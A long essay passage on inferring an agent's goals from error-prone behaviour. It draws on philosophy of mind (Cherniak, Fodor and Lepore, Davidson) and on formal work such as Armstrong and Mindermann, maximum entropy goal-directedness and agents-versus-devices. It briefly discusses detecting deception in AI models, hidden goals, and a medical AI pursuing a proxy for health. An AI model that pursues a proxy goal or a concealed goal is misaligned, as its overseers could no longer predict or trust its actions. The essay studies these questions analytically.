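As stated, the condition is too easy to meet. Suppose an agent in a maze with ten forks tosses a coin at each one, and a wrong turn ends the run. It will reach the exit about once in 1,024 runs, or about ten times in 10,000. By then, it will have repeatedly taken every turn that an agent that wanted the exit should take. It will also have taken every turn that leads to each dead end, so it would qualify equally well as wanting any of those.

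Cherniak therefore adds a negative condition, which requires the agent to refrain from enough of the actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The coin-tosser fails this condition because half its turns are wrong whichever destination an observer proposes. Cherniak points out that the condition also has implications for what the agent would do if things were different. An agent that tossed a coin and reached the exit on its only run would not have turned the other way if the exit had been on the other side.

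How many bad actions a goal ascription can tolerate depends on how often an agent choosing at random would act well. An agent that tosses a coin at a fork is right half the time, so one that is right at 40 per cent of forks does worse than chance. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and only one good one, a player who moved at random would find the good move about 3 per cent of the time. A player who found it in 40 per cent of such positions would show considerable skill, despite being wrong more often than not.

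### Finding the threshold

Cherniak's argument shows that ascribing goals to an agent can help predict its behaviour only if the agent has some minimum of rationality. It doesn't show what that minimum is. "Some, but not necessarily all" fits both an agent that does slightly better than chance and one that errs once in a thousand actions.

Dennett raised this problem in 1971, when he asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the psychology of the particular subject. People have a rough theory of which inferences others find easy, and they expect others to draw the easy ones. Most people who believe that the match is off if it rains will readily conclude that it isn't raining if the match is on. Fewer will see that if there is someone whose arrival would make everyone happy, then everyone will be happy if everyone arrives.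 These two inferences have the same logical forms as the pair Cherniak uses.

How strongly a failed inference counts against an ascription also depends on memory and on how long the inference would take. A man who is thinking both that his landlord gets angry when he plays the trumpet and that he is playing it should realise that the landlord will be angry. If he doesn't, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the ascription. The failure is weaker evidence if he hasn't yet put the two beliefs together. If an inference would take a human longer than the universe will last, failing to make it is no evidence that the person lacks the belief or desire.

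On this view, the kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose two agents in a maze each take the wrong branch at one fork in five. The first goes wrong only where it would have to trace a long route on the map, and the second goes wrong where the exit is in plain sight. The first agent's mistakes can be explained by supposing that it wants to get out but can't plan far ahead. The second agent's mistakes have no such explanation, so they count more heavily against the claim that it wants to get out.

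Jago's examples show that such a theory can't assign an agent a single level of ability. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem will have far more intricate beliefs about it than about other branches of mathematics. A logician may prove a difficult theorem and then struggle with a corollary that looks simpler. Jago concludes that perfect rationality can't be revised downward by a uniform amount. He prefers to start with a small set of beliefs and add only what the agent could work out from them.

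A theory of what an agent finds difficult can also be too permissive. If an observer can call any inference the agent misses "hard for this agent", no failure can count against the goal ascription, and it predicts as little as one that requires no rationality at all. The observer has to establish what the agent finds hard from one set of tasks, then use that to predict its errors on another. For other people, we already know most of what they find hard from everyday experience.

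### Prediction without a standard of rationality

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that ascribing beliefs and desires rests on a norm of rationality. In their view, prediction requires only reliable connections, rational or not, between a creature's mental states and its behaviour. They point out that beliefs would have some predictive value even if creatures that believed both p and that p implies q came to believe q only 87 per cent of the time.

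Fodor and Lepore also describe a chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. His opponent can confidently set a trap without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. Similarly, a newspaper subscriber can predict that the paper will come tomorrow because the newsboy intends to bring it and people generally do what they intend. The subscriber needn't ask whether delivering it is rational for the boy. They say that people usually notice first that he is reliable, and only then suppose that he must have his reasons. As long as such regularities hold and the observer knows them, "people are free to be as crazy as they like".

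The predictability of some errors challenges Cherniak's claim that without rationality there would be no predictions. It also helps explain why some errors do less damage to a goal ascription than others. A chess player who misses every knight fork is easier to predict than one who blunders just as often but at random, and an observer can confidently say that the first player wants to win and doesn't see forks. Errors that vary from one run to the next have no such pattern.

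But the examples all involve people who are otherwise fairly rational. The chess player's opponent knows that he is losing by mistake because he plays sensibly the rest of the time. If an agent always did the opposite of what would satisfy its desires, it would walk into the dead end whenever it wanted the exit. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly, but would naturally say that it wanted the dead end. Unless a desire has some tendency to produce sensible steps towards its object, the agent's behaviour doesn't show what the desire is for.

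Fodor and Lepore write that anyone who thinks such predictions work only against a background of rationality still has to argue for that claim. Interpretationists can use the contrary agent to argue for it. The contrary agent is less of a problem for a representationalist such as Fodor, who can say that the agent's internal states settle which outcome it wants. An observer would then have to look inside the agent to find out.

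Some philosophers make rationality part of what the word "belief" means. Fodor and Lepore reply by inventing *shmeliefs*, which do everything beliefs do but don't have to be mostly true or rational by definition. If people turned out to have shmeliefs instead of beliefs, very little else would change. Philosophers could likewise define "goal" so that a very irrational agent has none, but something would still be driving its behaviour, and observers would still want to know what it was.

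### Charity and humanity

One rule for interpreting someone whose beliefs are unknown is the *principle of charity*, which W. V. Quine and Davidson made influential. Under this principle, interpreters should attribute mostly true and consistent beliefs to the person. Cherniak complains that in practice both men often assume perfect consistency. Davidson, for example, doubted whether anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak replies that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that this is sometimes the best explanation of what they do.

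Richard Grandy defended his *principle of humanity* in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). As Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* defines it, interpreters should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to reality in some way, and ascribe the ones they suppose they would have themselves in the speaker's circumstances. This makes the lemonade seller easy to interpret, because the customer can recall getting sums wrong herself and ascribe the same kind of mistake to the seller. Strict charity would require her to avoid ascribing a false belief or a faulty sum, even though one of them must be to blame.

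Stich similarly thinks that people measure others against themselves, not against an ideal. He illustrates this with two workers at a factory. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that caused an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but showing that entailment required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto had memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. It flashed, and he did nothing. He says he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

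Oscar and Otto each failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what he believed. People excuse Oscar because they would have done no better. They suspect that Otto had a hidden motive or never learned the instructions, because they can't imagine making his mistake.

Fodor and Lepore object to making ascription depend on what the interpreter could think or say. A three-year-old who hears an adult talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction can rightly suppose that the adult has beliefs about it that the child can't understand. On the view Fodor and Lepore criticise, the child's thought would contradict itself. The objection applies equally to errors, because an agent pursuing a goal might make a mistake that no human would. The principle of humanity is more defensible as a rule of thumb that works because people's minds are much alike.

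### Mistakes that people would not make

That rule of thumb fits language models less well because the tasks that are easy for them aren't always the ones that are easy for people. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss several examples from the research literature and their own conversations with ChatGPT. The systems date from the early 2020s, so the examples are evidence of how a model's errors can differ from a person's, but not of what current models can do.

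- GPT-4 was good at naming Tom Cruise's mother but bad at naming the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is his mother. On questions like these, Berglund and colleagues found success rates of 79 per cent in one direction and 33 per cent in the other.
- Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-3 for plans to rearrange a few coloured blocks. About 1 per cent of its plans worked, compared with 78 per cent of those that people produced.
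- ChatGPT could solve the puzzle of the farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When the boat was big enough for everything, it still sent the farmer back and forth.
- ChatGPT named the holder of the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, with a time of about five hours. Asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could cross on foot, it explained why this was impossible.

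For a person who knows that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother and is thinking about it, concluding that Cruise is her son is about as easy as inference gets. Someone who failed to do so would seem as baffling as Otto. An observer relying on the principle of humanity would probably decide that the model didn't know the fact or was hiding it. Both conclusions could be wrong. The comparison with people also needs care, because they too can find a fact easier to recall from one direction than from the other. Cappelen and Dever report that Berglund and colleagues cite psychological evidence of this.

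The same habit affects goal ascriptions. When an agent makes a mistake that no human would make, an observer may withdraw the claim that it was pursuing its assigned task, or look for a secret goal that would make the mistake sensible. An observer may also trust an agent too much. A person who can write a detailed plan for becoming a philosophy professor can also restack blocks, but ChatGPT's success in writing such a plan was poor evidence that it could restack blocks.

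Cherniak's approach suits such a system better because it ties the standard to what the particular subject finds easy. His examples are all human, though. He expects contradictions to persist mainly when they are hard to see or when the beliefs come up in different situations, but ChatGPT gave openly contradictory answers about the Channel one after the other. Applying his standard to a language model would require a separate theory of which inferences the model makes reliably, based on tests of that model.

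### When failures count against a mind

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs, goals and plans. They call the inference from poor performance to the absence of a mental capacity the *Performance–Existence Fallacy*. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs and desires. But Cappelen and Dever accept that some failures would rule out a mental capacity, and they examine three ways a critic might say that a model's errors do so.

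A critic might say that a model makes too many errors to have goals, but Cappelen and Dever reply that a success rate depends on who chooses the tasks. A child will count as an excellent planner if asked only how to eat a candy bar, and even the best human planner will fail if the problems are hard enough. A model will beat the child on some sets of tasks and lose on others, so the critic has to justify choosing a particular set. This is a fair demand, and Cherniak's approach suggests meeting it by giving the most weight to tasks that should be easy for any system with the ascribed goal and abilities.

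Another complaint is that the errors are too extreme. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who says "grilled cheese sandwiches" doesn't seem to have understood the question. Cappelen and Dever point out that an explanation can restore confidence that the speaker is answering sensibly. "Only on Tuesdays" makes sense from someone who thought the question was about yoga classes. They suggest that ChatGPT invented a Channel record because it had a strong compulsion to answer whatever it was asked. They also suggest that GPT-3 may have failed with the blocks because it lost track of where they were, not because it couldn't plan.

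Such explanations are credible only if they pass tests, and the river puzzle offers a simple one. When Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat at once, which suggests it had been inattentive rather than incapable. Researchers could test the explanation of the block failures by giving the model a written record of the blocks' positions after every move. If poor memory was the cause, its plans should improve.

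The remaining complaint is that models fail where failure makes no sense, as if someone who could add large numbers got one plus one wrong. Cappelen and Dever compare this with the hollow-mask illusion, in which people see the inside of a mask as a face that bulges outwards. The illusion doesn't show that people can't see, because human vision works well in a world where most objects bulge outwards. Training may have made different conditions normal for a language model, so a task that looks ordinary to us may be as odd for the model as a hollow mask is for us. If so, its failures on such tasks are weak evidence that it can't plan. They still matter for predicting what it will do, since people may well give it tasks outside its normal conditions, where the claim that it has a certain goal will be a less reliable guide.

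Some critics also offer a rival explanation of the successes. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that language models don't plan but approximately recall plans from their training text. Cappelen and Dever answer that recalling plans could be a method of planning. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different patterns of error. If a model relies mostly on recall, it should fail more often as problems look less like its training text, even when the solutions are short. It should fail more often as solutions get longer if the difficulty is in working through the steps.

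Cappelen and Dever's argument is strongest against people who infer from a few spectacular failures that a model has no mind. It gives less support to any particular goal ascription, which has to be weighed against other explanations of the same behaviour. Their bank robbery example shows how an observer might choose between explanations. A gang's safecracker fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, the gang should adopt that more modest description of his ability, because it helps them choose which banks to rob. If his drill slipped, saying only that "he can go through the motions of safecracking" would protect them from being wrong again but wouldn't help them plan a robbery.

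The same choice arises with an agent in a maze. If it goes wrong whenever the map is upside down, an observer should say that it wants the exit but can't read inverted maps. If its wrong turns follow no pattern, the observer could say only that it walks along corridors. That would be true on every run, but it would no longer predict which way the agent is likely to turn.

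## What mathematics shows about telling a goal from an error

An observer who blames an agent's wrong turn on bad planning is guessing both what the agent wants and how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. Their proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation it could meet, so watching more runs would not help.

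### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to infer the pair from it.

Any reward function can fit any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. At the fork, where the agent turns left towards the exit eight times in ten, at least four kinds of agent would behave alike:

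- A fallible exit-seeker loses a point for every step, so it wants the shortest way out, and it usually picks the better branch.
- A perverse exit-avoider gains a point for every step, so it wants to stay in the maze, and it usually picks the worse branch for that purpose.
- A flawless agent wants exactly what it does. On each run it wants to make whichever turn it then makes.
- An indifferent agent wants nothing, and has a fixed habit of turning left eight times in ten.

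Under the Boltzmann formula, the exit-avoider matches the exit-seeker exactly. The exit-seeker's branches were worth −3 and −5 points, with α = 0.69. The exit-avoider's are worth +3 and +5. If its α is −0.69, so that it favours whatever is worse for it, the branches get the same weights as before, 1/8 and 1/32. The match would hold in any maze because the two minus signs cancel.

The flawless agent's reward function is slightly harder to define because the turns are random. Armstrong and Mindermann count the whole history so far as part of the agent's situation, so the reward function can give a point for turning left on the first two runs, for turning right on the third, and so on through the list.

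This problem does not arise with perfect agents. An experimenter who can freely design environments can narrow down such an agent's goal by watching how it behaves in them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the conditions for this: the observer sees everything relevant, and the agent always maximises its reward and keeps exactly the same goal in new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. If an agent can make mistakes, testing it in a new environment produces more behaviour to explain without reducing the number of possible explanations.

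### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that an observer cannot solve this problem by choosing the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

Given a program for any pair that fits the policy, one short extra instruction, to apply the planner p to the reward R, produces the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to become the flawless agent, with a reward of one point for whatever the policy does and nothing for anything else, and a planner that takes the highest-scoring action. The indifferent agent is just as easy to write. These absurd pairs are thus about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

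Finally, the sensible pair is probably longer, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people wanted would have to specify how much of each offer was preference and how much was bias. Such judgments vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

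Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, which is more convincing for a human life than for a maze. If an agent has to cope with thousands of mazes, the shortest program for its policy may well be "find the shortest route, and follow it at four out of five forks", which already contains the sensible goal. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. The earlier steps also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the necessary operations briefly. They also show that counting a program's running time along with its length still does not favor the sensible pair.

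The case of the exit-avoider doesn't depend on a conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite of a sensible goal is always about as simple as the goal itself. Dennett's test for a real pattern also relies on the length of descriptions, so it can't tell the two goals apart either. An observer saves the same number of bits with "it wants the exit and errs one time in five" as with "it wants to avoid the exit and errs four times in five".

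Getting the sign of a goal wrong could do a lot of damage. If a machine tried to help an agent that wanted to reach the exit, but mistakenly inferred that the agent wanted to avoid it, the machine would lock the door.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People routinely ascribe goals to one another and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, premises about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could learn from behaviour alone.

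The most common such assumption in this research is that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the exit-avoider. It is a mathematical condition similar to Cherniak's requirement that an agent refrain from enough of the actions that would frustrate its desires. The result therefore supports the philosophers who start from rationality, but it also means that an observer has to assume their premise. The observer cannot discover from a record of turns that the agent is more often right than wrong about how to get what it wants.

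Assuming noisy rationality is a poor way to infer a goal when errors are systematic, as they were in the gem experiment. An observer who correctly assumes a particular limitation, such as short-sighted planning, can infer both the goal and the extent of the limitation.

The flawless agent passes any test of rationality, so an observer can exclude it only by making an assumption about what goals can be. The observer might require a goal to concern places or outcomes rather than the agent's own turns.

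Looking inside the agent could also help, because goals that are exact opposites in a given situation can lead to the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting as if he had the only hand that could beat hers. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing a big pot, because his manner makes her think he has the better hand.

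A reader of Alice's program could tell the two versions apart, because one estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But the reader has to be sure that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, which is much harder to establish in a brain or a neural network than in a tidy program.

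### When beliefs are unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann treat an agent's false beliefs as part of its planner. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats beliefs separately. It describes desires, beliefs and actions as an "intentional triad", in which anyone who knows two can make a reasonable guess at the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. The paper finds that language models are harder to interpret than animals because the observer knows neither their beliefs nor their goals.

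Suppose a language-model agent turns right at a fork in a maze. It may want the exit and believe it is on the right, or it may know where the exit is and want to see the dead end. The natural test is to change what the agent believes and watch what it does. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly isn't fooled, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors, but if it gives up, it may be tracking what the owner believes.

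Such tests are less reliable on language models. Rewriting the prompt may change the model's belief as intended, or it may only lead the model to play a part. In ordinary conversation, the experimenter also has little evidence besides the model's words, so when the model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to count as its belief. Smith and colleagues think agents with tools may be easier to study because their actions can conflict with what they write.

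McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let goals and beliefs vary together. They interpret a system by describing an environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives the best possible chance of success in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that most have many.

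They also prove that a description of this kind can single out a system's policy only if the policy involves no chance. An ideally rational agent would choose randomly between left and right only if both were equally good, and always turning left would then serve it just as well. No account of its goals and beliefs can then explain why it turns left eight times in ten rather than five. Agents with limited memory are an exception, because a driver who can't tell which junction he has reached may do best by turning at random. For other agents, explaining the 80 per cent requires a model of error.

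### Agents and devices

If every system can be described as pursuing a goal, an observer can still ask whether that description is better than the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by a goal that it pursues. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

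P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the actual behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

By this measure, a thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism and its supposed goal are about equally simple to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, a program that picks strong moves in the board game Go, only reacts to the current board and doesn't search ahead. But it has a stronger claim to having a goal than the thermostat does, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a description of its mechanism, which is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

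Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes. An agent in their model takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. At a series of two-way forks, an agent that chooses correctly k times out of T gets a probability of

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of T. If the agent is right at 8 forks out of 10, this is about twice the probability that coin tosses would give to the same turns. If it is right at 80 out of 100, the ratio is about 23 million to one. The error rate is the same in both cases, but a steady rate of error doesn't stop the evidence from piling up.

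Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agents had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Their devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, the calculated odds in favour of an agent were about 98,000 to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were only about 940 to one. The indirect route was longer and harder to reproduce with simple reactions, which outweighed the evidence its detours gave against an agent.

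Following the walls counted overwhelmingly as device behaviour. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the same path as a desire to avoid walls. In another test, the triangle appeared to change its mind about which balloon it wanted. A model with a single fixed goal did worse on this path than the device model, but a model that allowed occasional changes of goal did far better than either. A path that looks like bad planning towards one goal may therefore be good planning towards two goals in turn.

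The result depends on which descriptions are compared. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, Orseau and colleagues' method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Assigning equal probability to each of the four possible moves would have predicted its path slightly better than either the agent or the device descriptions did. The method's probabilities for agent and device must add up to 100 per cent even when both predict badly, so a high probability of agency means only that the goal descriptions predicted better than the device descriptions tested.

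### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses pure chance, rather than devices, as the basis for comparison. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is roughly how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given utility function.

The calculation starts with a utility function U. For every average level of success that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives them a model of a hopeless maximiser of U, a perfect one and every grade of competence between. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score of an observer who guesses at random:

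MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the models, D ranges over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The score is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right and moves one way or the other. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the score is

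1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The score is also the average evidence that each choice provides against the hypothesis that the mouse moves at random, so it is possible to work out how many choices an observer would need, on average, to reach odds of about 1,000 to one.

| Choices towards the cheese | Bits per choice | Choices needed for about 1,000 to one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
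| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

As with Dennett's noisy bars, errors lower the score gradually, so the measure provides no natural point short of chance at which an unreliable system stops having a goal. The first errors reduce the score most. Going from perfection to one error in ten lowers it by almost half, while going from 60 per cent correct to 50 lowers it by only 0.03 bits. But a low score per choice can add up to strong evidence over enough choices. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 60 per cent of the time looks almost aimless on any one day, but an observer who watched it for a year could be confident that the cheese affected where it went.

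A mouse that goes towards the cheese 20 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, the same as one that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. One that always runs away scores a full bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident. They also offer a signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random choice. This version suits goal ascription better, since few people would say that a mouse that flees from cheese is pursuing it. But choosing it amounts to assuming that systems tend to promote their goals rather than frustrate them, the same premise that rules out the exit-avoider.

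MacDermott and colleagues prove several other properties:

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. A mouse is no more goal-directed because someone values the cheese at ten points and not one.
- The score is zero for a system that acts uniformly at random. It reaches its maximum when the system always takes the only best action, or always the only worst one. The maximum is one bit for each two-way choice and two bits for each four-way choice, so larger tasks allow higher scores.
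- A system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect.
- If a system influences a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. An agent that gets out of the maze by standing in front of an automatic door scores at least as high for reaching the door as for getting out. The measure does not separate ends from means.

When the utility function is unknown, an observer can search a class of them and report the highest score. But if the class includes rewards for the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score and again counts as a flawless agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the system's position. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. It makes more sense to measure this for the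 files and websites that the text changes.

The choice of utility function strongly affects how the measure treats errors. Suppose that every run through a maze has ten two-way forks and that only one of the 1,024 possible routes ends at the exit. An agent that turns correctly at each fork with probability 0.8 scores 2.78 bits per run if the utility function gives a point for each correct turn. It scores 0.58 bits if the only reward is for reaching the exit, which it does in 11 per cent of runs. An agent that always takes nine correct turns and then gets the last one wrong scores about a thousandth of a bit for reaching the exit, and its score is negative in the signed version of the measure. For reaching the spot where it ends up, it scores the full ten bits. Counting correct turns would not show that the agent reliably reaches that spot. The calculation doesn't distinguish an agent that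 wants to be there from one that wants the exit but can't read the last stretch of the map.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made the agent choose more of its moves at random, its score fell towards zero. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of what an agent was trying to do. A low score may therefore mean an unreliable agent or an easy task, so comparing two agents is fair only if they face the same task.

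### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that mathematics can't tell a goal from an error. They start with awkward cases for the measure. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other, so every mouse scores zero, which is also the highest score available. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy again does equally well.

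These cases are less of a problem for the score than they look. Watching a mouse in a grid with no cheese gives no reason to think that it wants cheese or that it doesn't, and a score of zero reflects that. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe the score as evidence and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Scoring a system against what it is able to do would deal with some of the other awkward cases, such as a stone that cannot move towards the cheese.

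Rajcic and Søgaard raise a better objection, which they call granularity. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For any goal, an observer can add a condition and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by offering the mouse bread, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. The formula requires a utility function, or a class of them, as input and doesn't specify how to choose one.

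They also point out that the measure assumes a single decision-maker, with nothing else in the environment pursuing a goal. If two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may have lost the scent or may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. Existing methods for such cases become unworkable as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits the measure's practical use for language-model agents that deal with people and with one another, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure.

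Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system doesn't provide an objective measure either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, though they acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, since a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything.

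*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), one of their targets, had reported more success. Xu and Rivera regard a policy as goal-directed if it looks like the product of optimising for a few rare rewards, which requires planning ahead. They fine-tuned versions of a language model with feedback on either one word of each answer or every word. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell the versions apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a trace inside a model, but the trace is related to having a goal only if one accepts their definition.

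Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to model it, not a property of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. Each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A reward function that gives every outcome zero points is consistent with anything a system does, so observers need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues call that choice arbitrary, though they have not yet formally proved that agency depends on it.

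The scores depend on choices that an observer makes, but that doesn't make them a matter of opinion. The speed of a train depends on whether someone measures it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who measures it from the platform gets the same answer. Likewise, two observers who agree on the utility function, the decisions and the maze will compute the same number of bits for an agent. Some choices are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest selecting a frame by how well it predicts, and saying that a broken thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees adds no predictions to saying that it is stuck.

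The measures are least reliable when an observer has no idea what a system's goal might be and searches a large class of utility functions for the best fit. The result then depends heavily on the class, and a close fit may reflect only the size of the search. The measures are much more reliable when there is a definite candidate goal. A language-model agent usually has one, because someone has given it an instruction. An observer can then test whether "it is trying to do what the instruction says" predicts the agent's actions better than chance, a simple reactive rule, and a few specific rival goals. Rajcic and Søgaard can accept this much, since they say they are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

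### What behaviour reveals about new situations

People ascribe goals largely to predict what a system will do in situations where they have not yet observed it, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure covers only the situations in which the system was measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different parts of the maze.

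Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict beyond those circumstances. They make the observer's task easier by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always does what it believes will best achieve that goal, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct for the environment in which the observer has watched it. The observer does not know how the agent thinks those effects come about.

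Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make patients healthy. The patients' health also depends on whether their blood pressure is at a certain level. An observer has complete statistics on how patients do under each treatment. Doctors now want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the statistics. In the first, B would help 80 per cent of the new patients and A would help 20 per cent. In the second, B would help 40 per cent and A would help 80 per cent. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which set it believes, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

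The reason is that only two patients in five had that blood pressure naturally. The statistics show how those patients fared, but contain nothing about what would happen to the other three if a drug brought them to the same level. Bellot and colleagues turn this into exact limits. Treatment B's advantage in the AI's eyes, on a scale from −1 to 1, must be at least

P(level and healthy, under B) + P(level and not healthy, under A) − 1

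which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 here. A similar sum shows that it can be at most 0.8. Since the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

An observer can predict more when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that nine patients in ten already had that blood pressure, and that among them treatment B worked for 90 per cent and treatment A for 20 per cent. The lower limit becomes 0.81 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.53, so the AI is certain to choose B. Observing the agent in several different environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns of an unspecified change in the patients, the range is always the full −1 to 1, however much behaviour the observer has recorded.

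Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the agent is perfect. If its beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range in the medical example widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI is pursuing a stand-in for health that is present in at least 90 per cent of healthy patients, the range is between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the stand-in relates to health, the range is again between −1 and 1. If the agent overlooks small differences between options, the observer can rule out an option only when another beats it by more than the agent might overlook. Where the lower limit was 0.53, the prediction still holds for an agent that overlooks differences of up to half a point.

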